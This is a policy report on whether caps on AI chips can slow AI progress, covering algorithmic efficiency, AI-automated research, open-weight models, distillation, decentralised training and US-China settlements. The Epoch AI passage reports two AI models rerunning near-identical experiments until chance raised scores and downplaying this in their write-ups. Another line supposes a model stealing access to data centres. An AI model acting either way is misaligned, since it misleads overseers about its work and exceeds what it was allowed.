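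The other scale-dependent change was a new rule, known as Chinchilla, for dividing compute between a larger model and more training data. It gives nearly the same answer as the old rule in small runs and a much better one in large runs. For a run of 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, typical of 2023, the estimated gains are

352 (LSTM to early Transformer) × 3.7 (Chinchilla) × 2.6 (all other changes) ≈ 3,400

The two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of the total gain, measured on a logarithmic scale because the gains multiply. At 10^16 FLOP, the same innovations would give only about a 20-fold gain, less than the improvement in hardware over a decade.

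Gundlach and colleagues estimate that methods that work equally well at every scale improved efficiency less than tenfold over eleven years, or at most 23% a year. If only these methods kept improving at that rate under a treaty's hardware cap, a project that needs 10,000 H100s today would take about 22 years to shrink to 100. If efficiency instead tripled every year, it would take about four years.

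Gundlach and colleagues also calculate how much growing compute can distort efficiency estimates. An unchanged design trained with more compute every year would seem to improve by 63% a year compared with an LSTM and not at all compared with an ordinary Transformer.

Apart from the long extrapolation, their experiments leave out improvements in training data and everything since 2023. The researchers may also have understated how much gains depend on scale, because they credit mixture of experts, a design that uses only part of the model for each token, with a constant twofold gain. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two other studies in which the gain rose with compute and was much larger, 7-fold at 10^22 FLOP in one and 20-fold at 10^20 FLOP in the other.

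In *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025), Sanderson, Foley and colleagues reviewed published results for seven methods and came to a similar view. They call four compute-dependent, including the Transformer, with a 20- to 50-fold gain, and mixture of experts, with a 7- to 11-fold gain. None of the three compute-independent methods halved the training compute, although one, FlashAttention, made training two to four times as fast by using the chips' memory better.

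They also trained models of about 50 million and 110 million parameters in a small experiment. Two compute-dependent methods made the smaller model worse, with gains of 0.67 and 0.52 (where 1 means no change), and nearly matched the baseline in the larger one, at 0.93 and 0.96. The improvement with size fits the theory, although neither method beat the baseline. The three compute-independent methods together gave a 3.5-fold gain in the smaller model but only a 1.8-fold gain in the larger. That gain nearly halved as the model roughly doubled in size, so it was not really independent of scale, and two sizes are too few to tell whether it would keep shrinking.

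Sanderson and colleagues conclude that hardware controls would slow progress without stopping it. One of their examples is DeepSeek-V3, which took 2.8 million chip-hours to train, compared with 30.8 million for Llama 3.1 405B, a model of similar ability. DeepSeek managed this under US export controls, but those are much looser than the limits in the draft treaties. With 16 chips of the same kind, the run would have taken 20 years. Josephson, a co-author of the study, adds in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (2025) that DeepSeek's most valuable methods work best at scale.

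### Inventing a method takes less compute than profiting from it

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) seems at first to contradict this. Barnett, who also helped write the draft international agreement, listed 36 pretraining innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. The original paper for each innovation was used to estimate how many operations the experiments took and how fast the hardware was. Either a cap of eight H100s or a cap on total operations equal to GPT-2's training compute would have ruled out only about half of the innovations.

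A quarter of the 36 algorithmic advances needed almost no training compute, because they do the same calculation more efficiently and can be checked without training a whole model. Some still needed a lot of hardware for a short time. Developing ZeRO, a method of spreading training over many chips, took the equivalent of about 50 H100s.

The Transformer was one of the inventions that took little compute. Its inventors worked on a single machine with eight P100 chips, and all the experiments in their paper used about 4 × 10^19 FLOP in total. One H100 could repeat them in little more than a day. Yet the Transformer is also the main scale-dependent innovation in the other two studies. These findings are compatible because Barnett measured the compute used to invent a method, while the others measured how much the method helped at different scales. Sanderson and colleagues make the same distinction.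 They use "compute-dependent" to describe the scale at which a method helps, and researchers may well discover such a method in a small experiment.

A cap on compute therefore affects different methods differently.

| Kind of method | Example | Likely effect of a cap on compute |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap to invent, useful at any scale | Layer normalisation, which steadies the numbers inside a model | Little; researchers can find it and use it fully |
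| Cheap to invent, more useful at scale | The Transformer | Researchers can find it, but its benefit stops growing at the cap |
| Hard to notice in small runs | The Chinchilla rule | Researchers may miss it or find it later |

Methods that work best at large scale would add to the unused progress that builds up under a limit, because developers would get their full benefit only when they scaled up again.

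It is hard to say how many methods belong to the third kind. Barnett's figures leave out failed experiments and most of the later testing to confirm that a method still helps in large models, so the research used more computing power than they show. But scientists with few chips would probably run smaller experiments and stop the unpromising ones sooner. They might also look for different methods. Forethought cites evidence that filtering training data helps small runs and can hurt very large ones, so a capped project might benefit from ideas that are no use to the leading companies.

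Davidson has argued that researchers can extrapolate from small experiments, and that algorithmic progress has not slowed even though fewer research projects are large by the standards of the day. Josephson replies that the meaning of "small" has changed. An experiment on dozens or hundreds of H100s is small compared with a leading company's final training run, but it is large enough to show which methods will work at scale. Barnett finds the same trend. The compute used to develop new methods grew about 2.5-fold a year, and if this continues, the median innovation in 2028 will use about 1,000 H100s. Some of this growth may have occurred only because researchers use the chips they have.

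The effect on research depends heavily on where a treaty sets its limit. If a treaty allowed at most 16 H100s outside monitored sites, experiments of the size Josephson describes would have to run under inspection. A ban that starts at 10^27 FLOP would hardly affect them.

None of the three studies measured reinforcement learning, which produced much of the recent progress. Forethought thinks the gains from reinforcement learning probably depend on scale too, since a model has to succeed at a task some of the time before it can learn from its successes, and small models stop improving sooner. But nobody has measured those gains at different amounts of compute, as Gundlach and colleagues did for pretraining. The figure of 23% a year therefore covers only pretraining methods, and a treaty's drafters should not rely on it for AI as a whole.

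### Automated research on fixed hardware

All of these studies cover past research by people. If AI systems took over the research, algorithms might improve much faster on the same chips, and each improvement would make the AI researchers more capable or cheaper to run. The result could be a software intelligence explosion, in which AI improves itself rapidly without new hardware.

Whether this can happen depends, in many models, on a ratio that Davidson calls r:

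r = growth rate of algorithmic efficiency ÷ growth rate of research inputs

In the simplest version, progress accelerates if r is above 1, because the feedback outpaces the growing difficulty of finding new ideas, and fades out if r is below 1. Researchers often estimate r from periods when companies were also adding training compute. The gains from some methods depend on scale, so these estimates are too high for a world with a fixed number of chips.

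Davidson illustrates the correction with invented numbers. A company trains a model with 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10^25 FLOP in 2026. Matching the new model with the 2025 methods would have taken 10^26 FLOP, so the company's methods seem to have become 3.3 times as efficient. But if the company uses the 2026 methods with only 10^25 FLOP, the 2025 methods need 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP to match the result, so the new methods are only 2.5 times as efficient at that scale. In terms of growth rates, this lowers r by about a quarter, so an r of 1.5 would stay above 1 but an r of 1.2 would fall to about 0.9.

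Companies probably compare their methods more than once a year, so Davidson expects the real correction to be smaller and to make an explosion on fixed hardware only slightly less likely. Only the companies can confirm this, and Davidson asks them to publish the data.

The best evidence on how much AI already speeds up research comes from the evaluation group METR, whose staff examined Anthropic for eleven weeks between August and October 2026. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's estimates that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before on well-defined tasks, and that AI accounts for roughly 80% of the current acceleration. Faster growth in training compute does not explain the speedup. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration in the next year.

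The estimate ranges from 1.1-fold to 2.9-fold depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4-fold when METR includes other companies' models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) relays two possible explanations for the lower figure: the scores of Anthropic's earlier models may be too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't settle the matter.

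Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that if AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more. (Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.) Models improve through training compute as well as through better algorithms. If only the algorithms speed up, they have to improve about two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Cotra then assumes that research labour and the compute for experiments are equally important:

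rate of algorithmic progress ∝ √(research labour × experiment compute)

If compute for experiments stays fixed, making algorithmic progress two to three times as fast requires four to nine times as much labour. Cotra raises the labour estimate to about ten times because faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times. If faster progress in turn speeds up research, Cotra's naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

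The same formula gives a rough idea of what a chip limit could do. Cutting experiment compute to a quarter would halve the rate of progress, and offsetting that would take four times as much labour. AI systems that do research also run on chips, so if they did all the research, a treaty that halved the stock of chips would halve both labour and experiment compute, and therefore the rate of progress. Better algorithms would then start to recover the loss by letting each chip run more of these systems, which is the feedback that r describes.

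However, Anthropic was also adding hardware, and its spending on compute has been growing about fourfold a year. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that as AI made its researchers more productive, Anthropic had a strong incentive to give them more compute for experiments. Allowing for this brings AI's share of the acceleration below 50%. METR ruled out training compute as the explanation, but experiments are a separate use of chips. If Tadepalli is right, a freeze on chips would remove a good part of the acceleration, and a limit on research compute would slow progress more than METR's 80% suggests.

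AI working alone was much less impressive in a test by Epoch AI. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) gave two models 3,000 chip-hours each to invent a training technique. They compared the results with a recent human-designed technique that the models had never seen, in which an AI teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human technique's gain after adjusting for its slower training. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 made no real improvement. Both models reran nearly identical experiments until chance produced a better score, and their write-ups downplayed or omitted this. Newer models that had probably seen the human paper in training did better but still fell short of the human technique.

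This is consistent with METR's finding, since METR studied people working with AI, while Owen and Bye tested AI working without human direction. They tested only one technique, and they note that recent models score far better than models from a year earlier would have. A treaty's drafters should worry more about how little computing the test needed than about its result. A cluster of 16 chips can supply 3,000 chip-hours in eight days, so a group below the draft agreement's limit could already run similar experiments. The models were held back by their ability, which a limit on the number of chips doesn't restrict.

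### Ban the research or publish it?

Some algorithmic progress would thus continue under a chip limit, and the two most detailed plans deal with it in opposite ways. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would ban research that leads towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. It warns that steady efficiency gains would eventually make ordinary consumer computers dangerous, and it doubts that anyone could or should monitor those. It also warns of sudden jumps, citing an estimate from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) that the Transformer alone cut the compute needed 7.2-fold (uncertainty range 3.3 to 45.7), equivalent to nearly two years of ordinary progress. If somebody made an approach other than deep learning work, it might need so few chips that the limit would not matter.

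The drafters believe only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for such research. Governments would check on them through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work. Inspectors who found an unfamiliar method in an approved training run would treat it as evidence of forbidden research. The drafters call restricting research "controversial and normally a bad idea", but see no other way to stop progress that needs few chips.

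The main objection is that such a ban would restrict a whole field of science and, like any limit on algorithms, still be very hard to enforce. Automation makes enforcement harder, because interviewing scientists won't reveal research done by AI systems, and a small group with good models might need few scientists. Forethought also questions how necessary the ban is. The drafters justify it partly by assuming that the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three each year, but if most past gains came from scale-dependent methods, it would fall more slowly under a cap on training. That weakens the argument from steady progress more than the argument from sudden jumps, because the Transformer was such a jump and its inventors needed only eight chips.

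Plan A would instead make all AI research public. Cotra (2026) explains in *Total research transparency would be nice* that anyone could see what a company's researchers see, including training code and designs, and could run the same experiments. Model weights would remain inaccessible, even to the companies' own researchers. If one side saw the other doing something dangerous, the two could agree to ban it, and experts at rival companies would be well placed to spot violations. Governments would also know how efficient the best public methods are, so they could roughly estimate what a hidden cluster of a given size could do with them.

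Cotra's enthusiasm comes partly from METR's experience of asking companies for information. For an earlier report, METR had to show that each question was obviously linked to the risk it was studying, so it could not just ask a company to describe its training in detail. But Cotra admits that full transparency would destroy extremely valuable trade secrets and require the United States to give up much of its lead over China, and expects something more limited in practice.

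The most serious objection to a chip limit is still that covert projects could also use the published methods. Forethought raises a different problem with Plan A, which would let the largest training runs grow from 10^26 FLOP now to 10^32 in 2035 while slowing progress in algorithms. As runs grow, methods whose benefits depend on scale become more valuable and easier to notice. If nobody had invented the Transformer by 2026, even a bad version of it would outperform an LSTM so clearly that researchers could hardly miss it. The two governments could still agree not to use a method, but they could not count on it staying undiscovered.

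The choice between the two plans depends partly on how closely future methods resemble past ones. If most new methods are useful mainly at scale, publishing them helps licensed data centres much more than a hidden site with 1,000 chips, and a research ban adds less to a cap on compute. If many of them work equally well on small clusters, publishing them helps every covert project, and the case for a ban is stronger even though inspectors would struggle to enforce it.

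## Which dangerous capabilities need few chips?

Even if algorithms never improved again, a limit on large clusters would miss some dangers. A group with few chips can train a public model further, train a small model on a large one's answers, build a model for one purpose, or let a model work longer on each problem. How much this matters depends on whether the harm requires one capable copy of a model or millions of them.

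### Models with public weights

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured how far open-weight models, which anyone can download, trail the best closed ones, using an index that the testing firm Artificial Analysis keeps comparable over time. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score 93 days earlier. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, and it grows by a day each day until somebody publishes a better open-weight model. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

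Other measures give a longer gap. Epoch AI puts the average since January 2026 at four months on its own index. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds a gap of four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see. Raschka adds that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they did not release. Three months is probably near the low end, but even ten months is short compared with the time needed to negotiate a treaty. By the time governments agree to restrict an ability that first appeared in a closed model, an open model may well have it too.

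Further training can improve a public model considerably. According to Maier (2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*), Kimi K3.1 Pro has the same base as the open-weight Kimi K3 and differs mainly in having had much more reinforcement learning. The score on Artificial Analysis's main index rose from 44 to 55 (Schock 2026, *Aufholjagd 🐉 Kimi K3.1 Pro rückt Claude Opus 5.5 auf die Pelle*), which put K3.1 Pro two points above OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and three below Claude Opus 5.5 (Willison 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). A small group would probably gain less, because it would have far fewer chips than Moonshot.

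Maier also describes how Moonshot measured the model's ability to write working exploits (programs that take advantage of a software flaw) and reduced it before publishing the weights. But Moonshot can't stop anyone who has the weights from training the ability back in.

A hardware rule can still apply, because the model has to run on chips. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, so its weights take up 1,400 gigabytes even at half a byte per parameter. The draft international agreement limits unmonitored clusters to 1,280 gigabytes of memory, so it would cover a group that holds the whole model in its chips' memory. A model half the size would fit below the limit. The draft's lower training threshold for existing models also formally applies, but an unmonitored cluster can reach it within months.

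According to *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, Plan A would stop companies from training new open-weight models after 2030, but nobody would search computers for old ones. The essay argues that companies would probably not be giving models away by then anyway, since the latest open-weight models already cost more than $100 million to train and those of 2030 might cost $10 billion. Chip controls make such a ban easier to enforce, because few organisations have enough chips to train the next model worth publishing.

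### Learning from a larger model's answers

In distillation, a developer needs neither the large model's weights nor the chips that trained it, only enough of its answers. Suppose a developer trains a model with 30 billion parameters on a billion tokens of answers. By the usual formula this takes

6 × (3 × 10^10) × 10^9 = 1.8 × 10^20 FLOP,

or about five days on one H100 at 40% utilisation. The small model will not learn everything the large one can do, but it may learn a particular skill well.

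It is unclear how much open-weight models owe to distillation. *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* (佘, 2026) reports that in the autumn of 2026, three US security agencies took action against distillation and OpenAI published its first report on its countermeasures. Moonshot attributes Kimi K3's performance to its own design work. 佘 argues that Chinese models don't depend entirely on distillation, because K3.1 Pro improved after American companies had tightened their defences. That argument is reasonable, but distillation could still have contributed a large share, because K3.1 Pro builds on a model from before the tightening and outsiders don't know how well the defences work.

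Counting the small developer's chips would not reveal distillation. Hardware rules can still help at the data centre where the large model runs. If a treaty already requires that site to admit inspectors, it can also require the operator to identify customers and look for accounts that collect answers in bulk. This is harder than watching chips, because many ordinary customers also ask a lot of questions. Monitoring accounts does not work if the large model has public weights, because the developer can then generate the answers privately.

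### Specialised models

A model built for a single task can be much smaller than a general-purpose one. Biology is the usual worry, because tools that predict how proteins or viruses behave could help somebody design a weapon and need far less compute than general-purpose models. President Biden's 2023 executive order set a separate reporting threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, a thousandth of its general threshold. Eight H100s can perform that many operations in a year, and the draft agreement would leave 16 H100s unmonitored.

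A limit on clusters therefore does little to reduce this danger. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* accepts that training compute does not track every risk and recommends using it only as a first filter. For biology, controls on laboratories and on companies that make DNA to order are more promising, because a digital design can cause harm only once someone makes it.

Coding models need more hardware. 字母榜's *什么？一个人就能训练大模型，指标还能硬刚K3V4？* (2026) reports that one researcher and a group of AI agents at the American start-up Mirendil built a coding model with between 100 billion and 500 billion parameters in three and a half months. The agents wrote more than 99% of the code, and the model came close to Kimi K3 on some measures in Mirendil's own tests. The company spent less than $10 million on agents, data processing and experiments, which may not include the final training run.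 At $3 per H100-hour, $10 million would rent about 1,300 H100s for the whole period. The project used AI in place of most of the staff but still needed the chips, so the draft agreement's limit on clusters would still apply.

General-purpose models can also be trained on clusters of about this size. In August 2026 the Marin project, which began at Stanford University, started training an open model with 535 billion parameters on 11 racks of Nvidia GB200s. The run is planned to use 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP over about three months, according to 虎嗅网's *斯坦福大学启动Marin项目，训练5350亿参数大模型并全程公开训练过程* (2026). The racks hold 792 chips, equivalent to roughly 2,000 H100s, which is too few for satellites to find reliably. The run would break the draft agreement's ban at 10^24 FLOP but would not need a licence under the two proposals that start licensing at 10^25. Hall's *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* (2026) reports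 that Marin has ten full-time staff and has helped to start two projects on biology models.

### One copy or a million

Developers can also get more out of a finished model by letting it reason for longer or make more attempts. Kimi K3.1 Pro, for example, has three settings for how much it reasons. A training threshold misses this compute, but a limit on chips applies, since an owner has to divide a fixed supply among problems:

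problems attempted = total compute ÷ compute per problem

A chip owner who uses 100 times as much computation on each problem can attempt only a hundredth as many problems. This seriously constrains anyone who wants to do a lot of work, but not someone who needs one good answer.

The second kind of user may need few chips for hacking. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported that GLM 5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, had turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working exploits before users received the update. Each exploit cost roughly $1,000. If all of that money went to chips at $3 an hour, it paid for about 330 chip-hours, or 21 hours on 16 H100s. A cap on clusters might limit how many exploits a group could produce, but it would not prevent the first, and one may be enough to do harm. The same is true of advice on making a weapon, because a single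 answer takes almost no compute.

Other dangers require many copies of an AI working at once. A few dozen chips could not run enough of them to take over a large share of a country's jobs, watch a whole population or do the research of a leading AI company. At Google's rate of use, one H100-equivalent handles about 60 tokens a second. If each agent needs that many, a million agents need a million H100-equivalents. Well-tuned software might let one chip serve ten agents, but a million agents would still need 100,000 chips, and a site or group of sites that size would be difficult to hide. A secret site with 1,000 H100s could run between 1,000 and 10,000 agents, which is enough for a dangerous team of hackers but small compared with what the leading companies can run.

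The two kinds of risk can overlap. A single copy of an AI model that steals access to other people's data centres could become a large deployment without its owner buying any chips. Registers and inspections would help if they led operators to notice and stop unauthorised work.

Consumer devices also loosen the limit on deployment, because many laptops already contain small AI processors that sit idle most of the day. Hazy Research's *Maximizing American Gross Domestic Intelligence with Hybrid Inference* (2025) estimates that running models on them would add 30% to 40% to American capacity, measured as available power multiplied by the intelligence a system delivers per watt. Laptops can hold only small models, so they could not run a million copies of Kimi K3.1 Pro. But distillation improves small models, and no register of AI chips would list the laptops.

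### Training across many sites

A developer might also train a model without a large cluster. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, distinguish two ways of doing this that people often confuse in policy debates. In distributed training, a developer links several clusters. In decentralised training, many people contribute their own machines over the internet. Both could make a project harder to detect and shut down.

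Distributed training already works well. NVIDIA trained a model with 340 billion parameters across two data centres about 1,000 kilometres apart, with about 1,500 chips in each, at more than 96% of the speed of a single site. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* argues that companies could train leading models this way, using sites near power plants with a few hundred megawatts to spare. Satellites can find sites that large. Whether a treaty's limit covers this kind of training depends on how the treaty defines a cluster. If it counts each building separately, a developer can stay under the limit by spreading chips across more buildings. The US rule of November 2026 instead adds linked data centres together.

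Decentralised training is much harder because home connections are slow. With ordinary methods and a typical upload speed of 60 megabits a second, training DeepSeek-V3 would take 5,000 years, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025). Newer methods have each participant work alone for longer and send heavily compressed updates, but these changes reduce performance somewhat. Going from one participant to eight is like losing a third of the training compute, and a simple extrapolation suggests that 10,000 participants would need six times as much compute as a single data centre.

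The table shows three of these runs. The training compute for the two 2026 models is estimated from their parameter and token counts, and the last column assumes 40% utilisation.

| Run | Hardware | Training compute | H100s that could match it in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024), 10 billion parameters | Up to 112 H100s in 14 groups | 6 × 10^22 FLOP | 5 |
| Covenant-72B (2026), 72 billion parameters | At least eight Nvidia B200s per participant | 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP | 38 |
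| Pluralis-8B (2026), 8.6 billion parameters | 330 machines, mostly with consumer graphics cards | 2.6 × 10^22 FLOP | 2 |

*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes its training run, which anyone could join, as the largest of its kind. The model scored 67% on a broad test of knowledge, slightly above the 66% scored by Meta's similar-sized Llama 2 from 2023. Each participant's eight B200s are equivalent to about 18 H100s, so the draft agreement would require them to be in a monitored site. The existing rule on clusters is therefore enough for a run like this.

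In *Agora*, Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026) trained Pluralis-8B in 40 days at 63% of the efficiency of a cluster of H100s. Machines joined 669 times and left 607 times without interrupting training, and no participant held the whole model. Inspectors could not have stopped the run by closing a single building. However, one central program admitted new machines to the network, and a project that recruits strangers over the internet can hardly stay secret. The effort also gained little, since 16 H100s could have done the same training in about 47 days.

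In December 2025 Epoch AI found that the largest training runs conducted over the internet used about a thousandth of the compute of the leading models. Their compute had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for leading models, and would catch up in five and a half years if both trends continued. Epoch AI thinks the methods could work at that scale but doubts that the networks will gather enough computing power this decade. The largest volunteer computing project so far, Folding@home, simulated proteins for medical research. At its peak speed it could have performed 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days, which is 20 times the draft agreement's ban but a fiftieth of the bans that start at 10^27.

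Plan A's planners estimate that training one leading model would take 5% to 10% of all the phones and computers in the world. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* concludes that nobody could enlist that many devices except perhaps a government like China's, and that even such a government could not do it secretly. Under the plan, if production of these devices were on course to reach about twice today's level, governments might cap it with tradable permits, require chips that can't train AI, or do both. At present growth rates, production would reach that level in the mid-2030s. But doubling the number of devices only halves the share that a project needs. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, the share needed to train a model of today's ability would halve in less than eight months, even with no more devices.

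## Would rival states accept limits when one side controls the supply chain?

A worldwide limit on chips needs the consent of both the United States and China. At the end of 2025, five American companies had about 14.3 million H100-equivalents, while China had about 1.8 million (9% of the world's total), including the median estimate for smuggled chips. The United States and its partners also host nearly all the chokepoints in the chip supply chain. A freeze on production would leave the five companies with about eight times China's computing power for as long as it lasted.

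China's response to a freeze should depend on what it expects to happen without one. In the short run, its share would probably fall anyway. Huawei's output is so small relative to the world's that China's share would be about 5% at the end of 2026, plus whatever it imports, smuggles or buys from smaller Chinese designers. In the long run, a fully Chinese supply chain could raise the share well above 9%. A five-year freeze might therefore suit China, but a permanent one would remove its best chance of catching up.

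The United States would also have to give up some sales of its AI hardware under a cap on chips. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, has described the American goal as "maximizing tokens inferenced by American models running on American hardware" around the world, according to Perry World House's *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0*. The administration believes this also preserves its leverage over AI.

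### Throttling trade to get a deal

In *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) proposed that the two governments jointly back the world's best AI lab. If both countries used the same models, it would matter less who owned more chips. In October 2026, soon after the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI had called for slower development, Goldstein and Salib (2026) took a harder line in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*. They argue that China will not sign a pacing deal (an agreement to slow the most advanced AI) that leaves it permanently in second place, so the deal has to be mutual, and that the United States should be prepared to threaten to throttle trade to get it.

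The threat and the offer depend on each other. If the United States offered only permanent second place, China could decide to endure the restrictions until its own factories caught up. If it offered equal terms without any pressure, China could keep buying chips and machines while it negotiated. The United States has a lot of leverage as long as China relies on imported DUV machines, foreign HBM and rented data centres abroad.

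The most common objection, which critics also make to export controls, is that using a chokepoint gives the other side a reason to replace it. Sun (2026) argues in *The Incentive Architecture Export Controls Cannot Reach* that tighter controls strengthen the Chinese incentive system they are meant to disrupt, because dependence sustains that system. This is a serious drawback, but China has already funded much of the replacement effort in response to existing controls.

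China can also retaliate. During the 2025 trade war, it banned exports of rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for magnets and electronics. Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026) calls the ban "crippling". The two governments then rolled back many of their restrictions. Just Security's *U.S.-China Competition Accelerates Across the Tech Stack* (2026) reports that by the end of 2025 the Trump administration was holding back new export controls, even in response to Chinese cyberespionage, because it feared upsetting the truce, and this fear makes US threats to restrict trade less credible.

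The United States has also been selling the chip access it would need to bargain with. In August 2025 it let Nvidia and AMD resume sales of some AI chips to China in return for 15% of the revenue, and in December it approved the more capable H200 (Bauerle Danzman, *A Strategy of Extraction*, 2026). In November 2026 it tightened the rules again, three days before Trump met Xi, without publicly offering to relax them in return for limits on AI. In *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026), Rhodium Group describes a choice between trading the controls away and enforcing them strictly, and expects something in between. Goldstein and Salib's plan requires both controls that hurt and a United States willing to lift them in exchange for restraint rather than money.

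Some American critics doubt that China would honour an agreement, however the United States obtained it. NIPP (2026), a defence think tank, argues that China has a history of taking the benefits of trade agreements while avoiding the obligations. This argument is weaker against a limit on chips than against a promise of good behaviour, because inspectors can count the chips in a declared data centre. It still applies to any chips that China does not declare.

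### How fast each side could rebuild

States would judge a settlement partly by what happens if it collapses. If the parties destroy the chips they give up, then

time to rebuild = time to restart production + chips needed ÷ yearly output

The table applies this to several settlements, starting from the holdings at the end of 2025. It assumes that fabs are still running, so restarting takes no time. It also assumes that each side keeps everything its main designer makes, which is 23 million H100-equivalents a year for Nvidia and 880,000 for Huawei. In practice, rebuilding would take some months longer because wafers take that long to pass through a fab.

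| Settlement | Five US companies, in millions | China, in millions | Time to make the missing chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze | 14.3 | 1.8 | Nothing to replace |
| Both sides cut by half | 7.2 | 0.9 | US 4 months, China 1 year |
| Equal ceilings at China's level | 1.8 | 1.8 | US 6 to 7 months |
| Equal ceilings at the American level | 14.3 | Up to 14.3 | China 14 years to reach its ceiling |
| Three million H200s for China in return for inspection | 14.3 | 4.8 | China more than 3 years to replace the H200s |
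| Each side destroys the other's chips | 0 | 0 | US 7 to 8 months, China 2 years |

The United States recovers faster in every case where both sides have to rebuild, so a limit on chips alone would give China little protection. China therefore has good reason to insist on limits for fabs in Taiwan, South Korea and the United States, which would require Chinese inspectors to work inside TSMC.

If the parties only stored surplus chips, a state could switch them back on within days. Even if the parties destroyed the chips, a state that wanted to break a ban would not need to replace its whole stock. It takes Nvidia little more than a day, and Huawei about a month, to make enough chips for a year-long training run of 10^27 FLOP.

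Closing fabs would cause a much longer delay, since replacing them takes years. The United States could not rebuild alone because it needs Dutch lithography machines and South Korean memory. If those countries stayed in the agreement, an American withdrawal would achieve less. China needs fewer partners to restart its existing fabs, but it would struggle to build more without its own lithography machines.

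### Four possible settlements

Equal ceilings are the easiest terms to defend in public. SALT I let the Soviet Union keep more missile launchers than the United States. The US Congress responded by asking that future treaties not set lower limits for the United States, and in 1974 the two governments agreed on a ceiling of 2,400 missiles and bombers each. For chips, the effect of an equal ceiling depends on its level. At China's level, the American companies would have to give up 12.5 million H100-equivalents, worth about $390 billion at the 2025 price of an H100. At the American level, they would give up only future growth, and China would be allowed to match them but couldn't do so for years. If China's output reached the 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents a year that Epoch AI's optimistic scenario gives for 2030, it could then close the gap in about a year.

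Proportional cuts reduce each side's chips by the same percentage, so the ratio stays at eight to one. They reduce how much dangerous work either side can do, and cutting both sides' chips by half would also halve the absolute gap. But a fixed ratio tends to last only as long as the weaker side tolerates it. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 allowed Japan three fifths of the battleship tonnage of the United States or Britain. Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would leave, and the limits lapsed at the end of 1936. A ratio of eight to one would be far harder for China to accept.

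A third settlement would give China chips in return for inspection. The draft treaty on the website If Anyone Builds It would reward countries for joining with the right to buy and make chips. Its notes suggest that members could also stop outsiders from renting chips in member countries or using AI models hosted there over the internet. A country that left the treaty could keep the chips it already had, so sellers would do better to deliver them in yearly instalments than all at once.

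It isn't clear how much China wants this reward. In the autumn of 2025, its internet regulator again told Chinese companies not to buy Nvidia chips, according to ChinaFile's *Chips and Soybeans*. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that China had ordered few H200s, AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports. Yet the scale of smuggling suggests that many Chinese companies want more chips than they can buy legally. The government may prefer independence to computing power in the short run. If so, lithography machines would tempt it more than chips, but the draft treaty restricts sales of those machines most.

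The journalist Sebastian Mallaby proposes a larger trade. According to a summary in Financial Radars' *For AI Safety, It's Time to Align With China*, the United States would drop its chip controls and work with China to keep advanced AI away from rogue actors. The model is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which five states kept their nuclear weapons and the other parties agreed not to acquire them. Such a deal would avoid dividing chips between the United States and China, but only because it would limit neither country.

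Plan A would instead rely on each side's ability to destroy the other's chips. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* doubts that either government would agree to this. A leader in Beijing would worry that an unstable American president might destroy China's chips over an unrelated dispute. A leader in Washington would worry that China might use the option deliberately, since the Chinese economy may depend less on AI chips. Nuclear deterrence relies on radar to detect missile launches, but experts would probably disagree about whether an AI project had become dangerous. One of the plan's authors replied that even a loose arrangement would be better than the present situation, and invited better proposals.

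The critic's worry about China is plausible for the first few months after an attack. After that, the capacity to make new chips would matter more. If both sides lost all their chips and production continued at 2026 rates, the American side would have 26 times as many chips as China after a year, up from eight times before the attack. China would then have a reason to attack fabs too, and most of TSMC's are in Taiwan, within easy reach of Chinese forces. Two countries can threaten each other's chips on roughly equal terms only if they can replace them at roughly the same speed.

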